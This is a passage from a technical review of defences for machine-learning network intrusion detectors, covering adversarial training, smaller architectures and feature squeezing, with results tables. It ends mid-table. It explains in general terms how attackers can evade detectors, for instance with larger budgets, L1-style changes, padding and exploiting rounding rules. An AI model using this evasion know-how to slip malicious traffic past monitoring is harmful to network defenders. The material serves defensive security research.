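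Some ensembles have little to gain from retraining. Zaro's undefended forest and XGBoost still detected more than 99% of malicious flows under the threshold search at ε = 0.5. The forest tested by Raj and colleagues had much more room to improve, but removing the timestamp and flow identifier from its inputs might help more than retraining.

### Early experiments on neural detectors

Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) believed their *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* was the first study of this defence for intrusion detection. They used 125,973 records from NSL-KDD, with 41 features each, and kept a fifth for testing. Their detector had two hidden layers of 512 units and labelled each record as normal or anomalous.

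On clean test data, the detector was 99.61% accurate. At high attack strengths, FGSM reduced this to 14.13%, and PGD and a similar iterative attack reduced it to 8.85%. Labelling every record normal would have given 53% accuracy, so the attacks must have made many normal records look anomalous as well as hiding malicious ones. A real attacker mostly wants to hide malicious records, so these figures do not measure how many of those would get through.

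They then mixed PGD samples into the training data, varying the attack strength and the share of adversarial samples, which they set to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

Training on adversarial samples made the detector more robust than training on clean data alone, and stronger training samples helped up to a point. A strong enough attack still reduced accuracy considerably. Raising the share of adversarial samples helped only when the training strength was 0.7.

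Debicha and colleagues suggest that once the detector has enough adversarial samples, further ones carry much the same information. That fits the min-max objective, in which the strength of the samples matters more than their number. They also found that accuracy on clean data fell slightly, probably because the adversarial samples had shifted the boundary between the classes.

Roshan, Zafar and Haque (2023) later reported much larger gains in *A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System*. Using part of CIC-IDS2017, they retrained a small network on samples from four attacks. These were FGSM, PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and JSMA, which changes only the few features with the most influence on the output. The network had three hidden layers of 50, 30 and 10 units and was 98.54% accurate on clean data.

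| Attack | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.95% | 98.70% |
| JSMA | 66.58% | 98.47% |
| PGD | 56.81% | 98.68% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 61.74% | 71.56% |

For three of the attacks, the retrained network was about as accurate on adversarial samples as the original network had been on clean ones. The published algorithm creates adversarial samples from the test data, retrains the network on them, and then measures accuracy on the same samples. If the experiment followed the algorithm as printed, this overlap between training and test samples could explain the result.

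The high scores may therefore reflect memorisation, and an operator cannot infer from them how the network would handle a new attack. A fair test would generate the adversarial training samples from training data, then attack the retrained network with samples generated from test data. The low score against the Carlini and Wagner attack is more informative, because the network misclassified more than a quarter of those samples even though it had trained on them.

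### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent experiments generate new samples throughout training. Both use UNSW-NB15, a dataset of simulated business traffic with nine categories of attack, and classify flows only as normal or malicious.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Heydari and colleagues (2025) train a network called ADV_NN, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The training budget rises from 0.01 to 0.2 over 20 epochs. Training minimises the loss on clean and adversarial records, along with two other quantities. Gradient alignment is the difference between the loss gradients for the clean and altered versions of a record. Feature smoothing is the difference between the last hidden layer's outputs for those two versions.

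In a 2026 paper with the same main title, Nasir and colleagues trained a baseline network with a similar combination of losses. Their own method, LARAR, adds a small classifier to each hidden layer and a term that measures how strongly each layer reacts to adversarial changes. They tested at ε = 0.3, twice the largest budget in the earlier paper.

| Study | Detector | Stated ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
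|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heydari and colleagues | Plain network | 0.15 | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| | Random forest | 0.15 | 95.2% | 49.8% |
| | Transformer | 0.15 | 93.0% | 62.0% |
| | ADV_NN | 0.15 | 86.0% | 83.7% |
| Nasir and colleagues | Plain network | 0.3 | 94.2% | 8.9% |
| | Adversarially trained baseline | 0.3 | 94.9% | 28.7% |
| | LARAR | 0.3 | 95.0% | 33.2% |

Adversarial training substantially raised accuracy under PGD in both studies, but to very different levels. At the smaller budget, the attack lowered ADV_NN's accuracy by only about two percentage points. At the larger budget, even the best network was less than 50% accurate. The networks also differ in clean accuracy, as well as in the budget they were tested at.

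Part of ADV_NN's apparent lead over the plain network may come from a weak baseline. The plain network reached only 78.6% on clean traffic, whereas a somewhat larger one in the 2026 study reached 94.2% on the same dataset. ADV_NN also has lower clean accuracy than the random forest, which matters on networks where most traffic is harmless.

The tuning results suggest that the two extra loss terms, gradient alignment and feature smoothing, contributed little. With both switched off, the network scored 85.35% on clean data and 82.25% under PGD. Heydari and colleagues describe this version as the standard network, but its PGD score is far above the 47.0% they report elsewhere for the plain network. The most likely explanation is that the tuning version was still trained on adversarial samples. If so, adversarial training produced nearly all of the gain, and the two loss terms together added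 about 1.5 percentage points.

The PGD tests were also weaker than their stated budgets imply. In the 2025 study, PGD starts from the original record and takes ten steps of 0.01, so it can change each feature by at most 0.10. The 83.7% score at ε = 0.15 therefore applies only to changes of up to 0.10. FGSM uses the full 0.15, and ADV_NN stayed above 80% against it, so the network has some robustness at that budget.

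The 2026 study has a similar limitation. Its PGD starts from a random point within 0.3 of the original and again takes ten steps of 0.01. Even if every step goes in the harmful direction, the average feature ends up only about 0.09 from its original value in that direction. This may explain why PGD did slightly less damage than the usually weaker FGSM, which cut the adversarially trained baseline to 27.0% and LARAR to 31.5%. A PGD attack with more or larger steps might lower both scores further.

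LARAR's improvement of 4.5 percentage points over the baseline also needs a different explanation from the one in the paper. The extra term multiplies each layer's sensitivity to adversarial changes by a weight that the network learns. It was meant to penalise sensitive layers, but training could also reduce the total loss by lowering the weights, and by the last epoch both weights had fallen from 1 to about −19. A negative weight rewards sensitivity instead of penalising it. The small classifiers attached to the hidden layers may have produced the improvement, or it may be chance variation between training runs.

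### The cost in computing

Adversarial training takes longer because each PGD step passes the batch forwards through the network and the gradients backwards. With ten PGD steps, this happens ten times before the usual weight update. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an average training time 8 to 10 times that of normal training, and this slowdown is the main reason for using fine-tuning.

For small networks, adversarial training can add little time in absolute terms. Heydari and colleagues trained ADV_NN in 18.43 seconds, compared with 11.54 seconds for the plain network. The increase is only 60%, possibly because loading data and other fixed tasks take up much of the time when a network is this small. Classifying a flow should take about as long as with the plain network, because adversarial training changes the network's weights but not its size.

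*DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, reduces the computation needed for adversarial training on tables whose features are all 0 or 1. It adapts a faster training method that carries a perturbation forward and keeps adding to it, instead of running a full attack from scratch on every batch.

Samples that obey the domain constraints take longer to generate. In the botnet experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD took 0.12 seconds per sample, while FENCE, an attack that keeps related traffic features consistent, took 0.95 seconds. At those rates, generating 10,000 samples takes 20 minutes with PGD and more than two and a half hours with FENCE. Retraining requires generating the samples once, but adversarial training requires generating them again in every epoch. Someone also has to write down the constraints, which usually requires an expert in the traffic.

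## Attacks that adversarial training does not cover

Adversarial training teaches a detector to resist the samples that one attack produces within a set limit on the size of its changes. A real attacker may make larger changes, find them with another algorithm, spread them differently across the columns, or be limited to changes that real packets can produce. In each case, the protection may fail to carry over for a different reason.

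### A larger budget

The min-max objective covers every change of up to ε. If the inner search finds the true worst case, the trained network also resists smaller changes, but the objective does not reward resistance to larger ones. The duration-only detector from the previous section has a weight of 5 and a margin of 0.9 on the malicious flow, so it catches the flow as long as 5ε is below 0.9. It still catches the flow at the budget of 0.15, but at ε = 0.2 the margin drops to −0.1 and the flow evades detection.

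Training with a single FGSM step may not even cover changes smaller than ε, because FGSM moves features by exactly ε and the network is not trained on anything in between. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained image classifiers on one-step adversarial samples and found that a fixed ε made them robust only to changes of that size. They recommend drawing a new ε at random for each training sample.

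*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier experiment in which larger input changes, crafted on another model, evaded a network trained on small ones. Because flow records have no human viewer to deceive, an attacker can add two thousand bytes of padding if one thousand is not enough to evade detection, provided the attack still works.

### Another algorithm

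Kurakin and colleagues also tested the network they had trained on one-step attacks against an iterative attack with the same budget. Both attacks pushed each photograph towards the class the network considered least likely. With or without adversarial training, the network classified 77% to 78% of unaltered photographs correctly. The table shows its accuracy under attack, with ε measured on the pixel scale of 0 to 255.

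| Attack | ε | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| One step | 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | 2 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The defence almost eliminated the damage from one-step attacks and did very little against iterative ones. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed this.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that training on one-step samples can lower the loss on them either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface sharply around each input. In the second case, a single gradient step points in a poor direction and produces a weak sample, while stronger samples remain within the perturbation budget. In an image network, the loss from a one-step attack was 19% of the loss from an iterative attack after ordinary training, and 7% after one-step adversarial training.

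The networks were also attacked with samples crafted on a different, undefended network. Such transferred samples are normally weaker than white-box samples, which are crafted against the target itself. An ordinary network misclassified 69.6% of the one-step white-box samples and 43.8% of the transferred ones. The adversarially trained network instead misclassified more of the transferred samples (36.3%) than of the white-box ones (26.6%). This is a sign of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because gradient-based attacks get no useful signal from it.

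The change can happen partway through training. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracked a small network learning to read handwritten digits. The one-step samples became more harmful at first, then quickly lost their effect, so the network had no useful adversarial samples for the rest of its training.

These experiments used images, but the mechanism does not depend on pixels. An intrusion detector trained on FGSM samples therefore also needs testing against PGD and against adversarial samples generated on another model.

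### Label leakage

One-step training can also produce a detector that scores higher on adversarial samples than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label y to compute its perturbation. In a two-class detector, the loss gradients for "malicious" and "benign" point in opposite directions, so FGSM moves a feature one way for malicious records and the other way for benign ones.

Suppose one column is a flag that is always 0 or 1 in real traffic, and raising it increases the detector's malicious score. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the flag to −0.1 or 0.9 on malicious records and to 0.1 or 1.1 on benign ones. A detector trained on these samples can identify the label from these values without learning anything about malicious traffic.

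Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial sample made using the true label but misclassifies one made from the same input without it. In an older classifier of handwritten digits, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, presumably because its changes are harder to predict.

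Other papers dispute that the true label causes the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect when the attack did not use true labels. It argues that training weakens the correlation between the gradients at the clean and altered inputs, until a step that should raise the loss lowers it. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found the effect in networks trained on samples aimed at the least likely class, and prevented it by starting each attack from a random point.

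Kurakin and colleagues suggest running FGSM with the network's own prediction in place of the true label, or aiming it at an unlikely class. Neither helps much with a two-class intrusion detector. If the detector is 99% accurate, its prediction is the true label for 99% of records, and the least likely class is the one it did not predict, so FGSM takes almost exactly the same steps as it would with the true label. Iterative attacks and random starts are better remedies for these detectors.

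A higher score on attacked records than on clean ones is a warning sign of leakage, but not proof of it. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) built a detector from seven classifiers and an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct benign traffic and flags records it reconstructs badly. They trained the detector on samples from FGSM and from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce records that another misclassifies as benign. The table gives F1 scores on NSL-KDD. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected.

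| Detector | Clean | FGSM | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined detector, adversarially trained | 84.2% | 89.2% | 77.2% |
| Gradient boosting, undefended | 80.1% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, undefended | 77.1% | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The combined detector gained five points under FGSM. The two undefended classifiers also improved, although they had never trained on FGSM samples, so the gain may not come from leakage. The attacked test set may have been easier or contained a different mix of records. Soltani and colleagues crafted the FGSM samples against a separate neural network, so the samples may also have been weak against the other classifiers. Whatever the cause, the 89.2% is weak evidence of robustness. The GAN samples were harder, and the defended detector beat undefended nearest neighbours on them by less than one point.

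### Training on several attacks

One response to these failures is to make the training samples more varied. In what they call ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues craft some of the samples against other networks, which they train beforehand and then leave unchanged. The network under training cannot weaken these samples by distorting its own loss surface, because their gradients come from those other networks.

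"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" proves that a network robust to the training attacks has a bounded error against a future black-box attacker, if that attacker is not much stronger, on average, than the ones in training. The paper's best network won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences, in which competitors attacked it without access to its parameters.

In intrusion detection, the same name can mean adversarial training of an ensemble of classifiers. Haroon and Ali trained an ensemble of a decision tree, a random forest, nearest neighbours and logistic regression on samples from PGD, JSMA and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries part of each step over to the next. They used FGSM only for testing, as the unseen attack. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy with ordinary training and after training on the three attacks.

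| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, three attacks | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 80.0% | 93.0% | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 73.0% | 85.0% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 82.7% | 99.9% |

Accuracy against FGSM, the unseen attack, rose by 17 to 34 points, but FGSM was not very different from the attacks used in training. PGD and MIM repeat the FGSM step, and all the samples came from the same kind of neural network, so the ensemble had in effect trained on samples similar to those in the test.

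Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy slightly, but in Haroon and Ali's experiments it raised clean accuracy by 13 points on NSL-KDD and 12 on UNSW-NB15. They describe generating adversarial samples from the test data. If the adversarial samples used for training also came from the test data, the ensemble was trained on altered copies of the flows it was tested on, which would inflate its accuracy on both clean and attacked records.

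Haroon and Ali also summarise a 2019 experiment by Martins and colleagues, who used a more varied set of four attacks: FGSM, JSMA, Carlini and Wagner, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. They applied the attacks to denial-of-service records, trained classifiers on three of the attacks and tested them on the fourth. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious record a higher score than a random benign one.

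Without the defence, the attacks reduced AUC by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CIC-IDS2017. Training on three of the attacks cut the reductions from the unseen fourth to 4% and 18%. This removed more than half of the damage, but a substantial part remained on CIC-IDS2017. The random forest was an exception, losing only 0.1% on either dataset.

### Another distance measure

Most of the attacks so far limit the largest change to any one feature (the L∞ norm). An attacker could instead limit the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) and put the whole change into one column. With a limit of ε, this lowers a linear detector's margin by ε times the largest absolute weight, instead of ε times the sum of all the absolute weights.

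Two detectors from the previous section show how much this matters. One has 80 columns weighted 0.1 each, and the other uses only duration, with a weight of 5.

| | 80 weak columns | Duration only |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Margin after L∞ attack, ε = 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| Margin after L1 attack, ε = 0.5 | 0.95 | −1.6 |

L∞ training favours the duration-only detector, which the L1 attack defeats easily. The L1 attack has little effect on the detector with 80 weak columns, because the attacker can reverse the evidence from only a few columns.

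In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that this conflict is sometimes unavoidable. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals y, while each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η shrinks as d grows.

With 100 weak features and η = 0.2, an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.4 can move the mean of every weak feature from +0.2 to −0.2. The weak features then all appear to come from the other class, so a classifier that relies on them fails. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can defeat a classifier that relies on the strong feature by reversing it from +1 to −1. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier, linear or not, has an average error of at least 50% across these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

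They acknowledge that real data need not be this unfavourable. In most of their experiments on images, the conflict was smaller. They trained networks on several kinds of attack at once, using either every sample or only the most harmful one for each input. This usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error against each attack, compared with networks trained on a single kind. The worst result was on handwritten digits, where a network trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks was only 52% accurate under attacks that did not use gradients.

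Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different kind of change to the input, may be robust to neither kind.

For flow records, large changes to a few columns are at least as natural as small changes to all of them. Padding, for instance, may change only the byte count and the columns derived from it. Most of the intrusion-detection experiments described so far trained and tested with L∞ attacks, so they give little evidence about attacks that make large changes to a few columns.

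### Real traffic changes instead of free changes

Feasible samples take longer to generate than unconstrained changes to the table, so Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) asked whether training on infeasible samples can protect against feasible ones. They tested this on the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets from CTU-13, using a fully connected neural network as the detector.

The PGD samples took little compute to generate, but unlike the FENCE samples, none of them satisfied the domain constraints. FENCE finds the column with the largest gradient, changes it, and updates the related columns to keep them all consistent. It uses a binary search to keep the total change within the budget.

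Both attacks had an L2 budget of 12 and ran for 5 iterations during training. Dyrmishi and colleagues then attacked the trained detectors with 100 iterations of FENCE, trying to make botnet records look benign.

| Botnet | Training | AUC on clean data | Accuracy under FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| | PGD samples | 97.3% | 100% |
| | FENCE samples | 96.6% | 100% |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.5% | 84.9% |
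| | PGD samples | 63.5% | 100% |
| | FENCE samples | 59.6% | 100% |
| Virut | Ordinary | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| | PGD samples | 78.8% | 100% |
| | FENCE samples | 71.9% | 100% |

The easily generated samples protected the detectors as well as the feasible ones did, and reduced performance on clean data less. The evidence is clearest for Neris, where FENCE completely defeated the undefended detector. The other two undefended detectors already withstood most of the attack, and the one for Rbot had an AUC of 50%, which is no better than chance.

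The perfect scores apply only to FENCE, a gradient-based attack. In the CAA experiment on another version of CTU-13, gradient steps had no effect on TabNet, but a genetic search defeated it completely. A similar search might also find evasions against the detectors trained on PGD samples.

Samples that take little compute to generate worked much less well in two other fields. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained classifiers on deliberate misspellings and attacked them by replacing words with synonyms. On a set of offensive tweets, this training raised accuracy under attack from 11.6% to 19.2%, while training on synonym replacements raised it to 43.2%. For Windows malware, they attacked a random forest with AIMED, which modifies real program files and checks that they still run. Retraining on PGD samples raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.8%, while retraining on AIMED samples raised it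 to 95.2%.

Generating more of the samples that take little compute to produce did not close either gap. Increasing the number of malware samples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no noticeable effect, and neither did training the text classifiers for 20 epochs instead of 5.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the changes the attacks make. They measure direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 if low-compute attacks and feasible attacks move a sample the same way and 0 if they move it at right angles. They measure size as the distance an attack moves a sample, divided by the distance from the original sample to the nearest real sample of the class the attacker wants to imitate.

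| Task | Cosine similarity | Size of cheap changes | Size of feasible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware result fits this explanation well, because PGD made tiny changes in a different direction from AIMED's. The other results fit less well. On Neris and Virut, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD did, yet PGD training gave complete protection. In the text tasks, the changes were about as similar in direction as on Neris and Virut, and much more similar in size, but the protection was weak.

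Two other findings may explain more. On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other column. For text, the synonym replacements covered a wider region of the classifier's internal representation than the misspellings did, so training on misspellings left part of it uncovered.

The malware experiment also used a different training procedure. The forest was retrained once, and its PGD samples came from a separate neural network, so poor transfer may have contributed to the failure. But retraining on samples from MoEvA2, a genetic attack that satisfied every constraint Dyrmishi and colleagues had written for the malware table, left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below that of the undefended forest. Satisfying the constraints therefore does not guarantee that samples are useful for training.

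A small trial is the safest way to decide whether to train a new intrusion detector on adversarial samples that are easy to generate but may not be feasible. The operator can train the detector on these samples and test it on a few hundred feasible ones. If the training does not help, the text and malware results suggest that generating more of the easy samples will not help either.

Mukhef (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, trained a transformer on samples that respect the constraints. On UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT, it outperformed tuned tree ensembles under constrained attacks. This contrasts with Zaro's finding that undefended trees resisted evasion better than undefended networks. The comparison with trees does not show whether feasible training samples work better than samples that take less compute to generate. Testing that would require training the same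 transformer on each kind.

### A smaller network instead of adversarial training

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, May 2026) suggests that a defender may do better to simplify the detector. The researchers evaluated about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to five, the number of features from 12 to 123, the activation function (the non-linear function inside each layer) and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start.

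Attack success generally rose with network depth and the number of features, except that networks with the smallest feature set (12) were easier to fool than those with 30 features at ε = 0.1 and 0.3. Networks with the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs, were harder to fool than those with the smoother ELU and Tanh functions. Dropout made little difference.

At ε = 0.5, an undefended one-layer ReLU network that used 30 features resisted attacks better than adversarially trained networks of four and five layers that used all the features. Average attack success was below 0.3 for the small network but exceeded 0.5 and 0.6 for the deeper ReLU networks, and it approached 1.0 for adversarially trained ELU and Tanh networks. The small network was also 99.94% accurate on clean traffic.

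elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that a simple architecture resists attacks better than adversarial training applied to a deep network. The comparison shows that one small network beat several large ones, but it does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because depth and feature count changed as well. Adversarial training may have helped the deep networks considerably and still not made up for their size. To measure its effect, they would need to train the same network with and without it, including the one-layer network.

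The budget also favours the small network. Under an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can change 30 columns by a total of 15, but 123 columns by a total of 61.5. A real attacker gains no such advantage when the flow exporter calculates more statistics from the same packets. If the attack had to obey domain constraints, the difference between the small and large feature sets might shrink.

A mismatch between training and testing could also have hurt the deep networks. elShehaby and Matrawy do not state which attack or budget they used for adversarial training. If they trained at an ε much smaller than 0.5, the result partly reflects the weakness against larger budgets described above.

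They attribute part of ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, since its gradient is exactly zero for negative inputs. All three attacks rely on gradients, so some may have failed to find evasions that exist. Testing the small network on adversarial samples crafted against an ELU or Tanh network of the same size would show how much of the small network's advantage remains when the attacker does not need its gradients.

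## Feature squeezing on tabular data

Feature squeezing makes a detector's inputs coarser, for example by rounding them, so that many slightly different records become the same record. If an attacker shifts a feature by less than the rounding step, the rounding may erase the change. Unlike adversarial training and simpler architectures, feature squeezing doesn't change the detector itself.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) introduced the method for images. They argued that an input often has more possible values than the task needs. A greyscale pixel can take 256 values, yet people can easily read a handwritten digit in pure black and white. The unneeded values give an attacker more room to search for adversarial samples.

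Feature squeezing has been tested on images with two kinds of squeezer. One rounds each pixel to fewer bits, which can remove small changes to many pixels. The other smooths the image, for example with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. The median filter works best against large changes to a few pixels, because an isolated extreme value is rarely the median of its window.

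### Correcting an input and detecting an altered one

Squeezing has two uses. To correct an input, the classifier reads only the squeezed version and outputs a label as usual. To detect an altered input, the classifier reads both versions, and the program measures how far the two predictions differ:

$$s(x) = \left\| g(x) - g(Q(x)) \right\|_1$$

Here g(x) is the list of class probabilities for the original record, and g(Q(x)) is the list for the squeezed record. The score s is the sum of the absolute differences between them and ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a two-class detector gives an altered malicious flow a 20% probability of being malicious, and 85% after squeezing. The malicious probability rises by 0.65 and the benign probability falls by 0.65, so the score is 1.3.

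The program flags an input if its score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold so that at most 5% of unaltered training images scored above it, a method that requires no adversarial samples. When they combined several squeezers, they used the largest score.

Rounding gave mixed results when used as a correction. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under FGSM and the L2 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack.

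| Precision per colour | Unaltered | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (original) | 94.84% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 bits | 94.55% | 17% | 40% |
| 4 bits | 93.11% | 21% | 84% |

Rounding often removes the minimal changes that the Carlini and Wagner attack makes. It had little effect on FGSM's larger changes.

Xu and colleagues do not recommend using a squeezer as the only defence, because an attacker who knows the rounding rule can exploit it. If the classifier rounds every pixel to black or white at 0.5, an attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

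Detection worked better, with the best combination of squeezers catching 98% of successful adversarial samples on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The false positive rates were 4% to 8%. On CIFAR-10, however, the same combination caught only 21% of successful FGSM samples. If a change is so large that the classifier gives the same wrong answer before and after squeezing, the score stays low.

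These rates are for static attackers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes samples that remain adversarial after rounding. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) evaded the combined detector with stronger attack settings.

An intrusion detector can treat a flagged flow as an alert. But benign flows greatly outnumber malicious ones on most networks, and a 5% false positive rate produces 50,000 false alerts per million benign flows.

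### Rounding to five bits

For a feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rounding to b bits works as follows:

$$Q_b(x) = \frac{\text{round}\left(x\,(2^b-1)\right)}{2^b-1}$$

With b = 5, the formula multiplies the value by 31, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 31. This leaves 32 levels spaced about 0.032 apart.

| Value | Multiplied by 31 | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13.02 | 13/31 ≈ 0.419 |
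| 0.43 | 13.33 | 13/31 ≈ 0.419 |
| 0.44 | 13.64 | 14/31 ≈ 0.452 |

An attacker who moves a feature from 0.42 to 0.43 does not change the squeezed input, because both values round to 13/31. Moving it from 0.43 to 0.44 raises the rounded value to 14/31, so a change of 0.01 grows to 0.032. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, also warns that a badly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation.

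Rounding does not make changes smaller on average unless the original values lie away from the thresholds. Suppose an attacker shifts 80 columns by 0.01 each, a total change of 0.8, and the values are spread evenly between levels. Each column then has a 31% chance of crossing a threshold and moving by 0.032. About 25 columns move, so the total change is still about 0.8. A linear detector that gives every column the same weight would lose about as much of its margin as it did without rounding.

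Handwritten digits suit one-bit rounding because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The only threshold is at 0.5, so a change of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. One-bit rounding raised accuracy under FGSM from 54% to 92% and lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by only 0.1 points.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* gives a variant of the formula that rounds down instead of to the nearest level. With this variant, all three values in the table become 13/31, and the next threshold is at 14/31, or about 0.452. The library rounds the inputs whenever it trains or queries the classifier, but does not compare predictions. An experiment that uses this function therefore tests only correction, unless the researchers add the comparison.

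### Why a flow record is not an image

A median filter relies on neighbouring pixels usually showing the same object and having similar values. Neighbouring columns in a flow record have no such relationship. Suppose three neighbouring columns hold a scaled duration of 0.02, a connection flag of 1 and a scaled packet count of 0.01. A median filter with a window of three columns replaces the flag with 0.02. If another flag set to 1 had been next to it, the flag would have kept its value, so the result depends on the order in which the exporter happens to write its columns.

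Rounding can be applied to each value separately, but each column needs a sensible scale. Designers often rescale a column so that its smallest training value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. If the longest flow lasts 120 seconds, one five-bit step is 3.9 seconds, and every flow shorter than about 1.9 seconds rounds to zero. A name lookup that takes a few milliseconds and a login attempt that takes 1.5 seconds then have the same rounded duration.

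A logarithmic scale spreads out the short flows. The table compares five-bit rounding on the two scales, using log(1 + duration) for the logarithmic one and converting the results back to seconds.

| True duration | Rounded on the linear scale | Rounded on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 s | 0.59 s |
| 1.9 s | 0 s | 1.95 s |
| 2 s | 3.9 s | 1.95 s |
| 4 s | 3.9 s | 3.7 s |
| 50 s | 50.3 s | 46.8 s |

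If an attacker shortens the 2-second example flow by a tenth of a second, its rounded duration drops from 3.9 seconds to zero on the linear scale but stays the same on the logarithmic scale. With log scaling, only flows shorter than 0.08 seconds round to zero, but long flows are rounded more coarsely, and the last step is about 17 seconds wide. Log scaling also does not remove large changes, as doubling the duration from 2 to 4 seconds still moves it by three levels.

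Outliers also widen the steps on a linear scale. In the packet-length column, four samples raised the maximum from 1,500 bytes to about 6,000, which would widen a five-bit step from 48 bytes to 194.

A designer can choose a different precision for each column. A flag needs only one bit because its real values are 0 and 1. If FGSM raises a flag from 0 to 0.1, five-bit rounding leaves it at 0.097, whereas one-bit rounding restores it to 0. However, one-bit rounding only removes values that no real flow could have. If an attacker can set the flag in real traffic, no level of rounding can undo a change from 0 to 1.

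Categories with numeric codes should not go through the formula. Port numbers run up to 65,535, so five-bit rounding sends every port below 1,058 to zero. This makes port 22, used for remote login, indistinguishable from ports 80 and 443, used for web traffic. Protocol numbers run up to 255, so TCP's number, 6, becomes 8.2, which is not a valid protocol number. One-hot encoding avoids these problems by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones.

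Rounding each column separately also breaks the relationships between columns. After squeezing, the mean packet size of a genuine flow may no longer equal its bytes divided by its packets. Any check of those relationships therefore has to run on the original record.

In tree ensembles, rounding can move a value across a tree's threshold. The earlier tree flags flows above 1,800 bytes per second. If this column is rounded to the nearest multiple of 2,000, an attacker who slows a malicious flow to 1,700 no longer evades detection, because 1,700 rounds to 2,000. But a benign flow at 1,600 also rounds to 2,000 and raises a false alarm. Training the tree on rounded data would not fix this, because the benign flow would still have the same value in this column as a malicious flow at 2,000. The tree would need another column to separate them.

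### APELID+

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025) combined feature squeezing with adversarial retraining. They started with APELID, an ensemble that takes a weighted average of the class probabilities from four tree-based models and one neural network. The neural network has a weight of 0.1, and the tree-based models share the other 0.9.

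The defended version, APELID+, retrains the tree models on samples from ZOO and HopSkipJump, and uses squeezing mainly to protect the neural network. It rounds features to five bits and flags a record if the prediction scores differ by more than 0.1. Flagged records are to be "discarded or reclassified". Nguyen and colleagues also mention a median filter with a 2 × 2 window, but do not explain how to apply a two-dimensional window to a single row. A window covering two rows would mix the features of unrelated flows.

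They tested both versions on 42,634 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with one benign class and eleven attack classes. The table gives accuracy for the neural network alone and for the whole ensemble.

| Attack | Network, undefended | Network, defended | Ensemble, undefended | Ensemble, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
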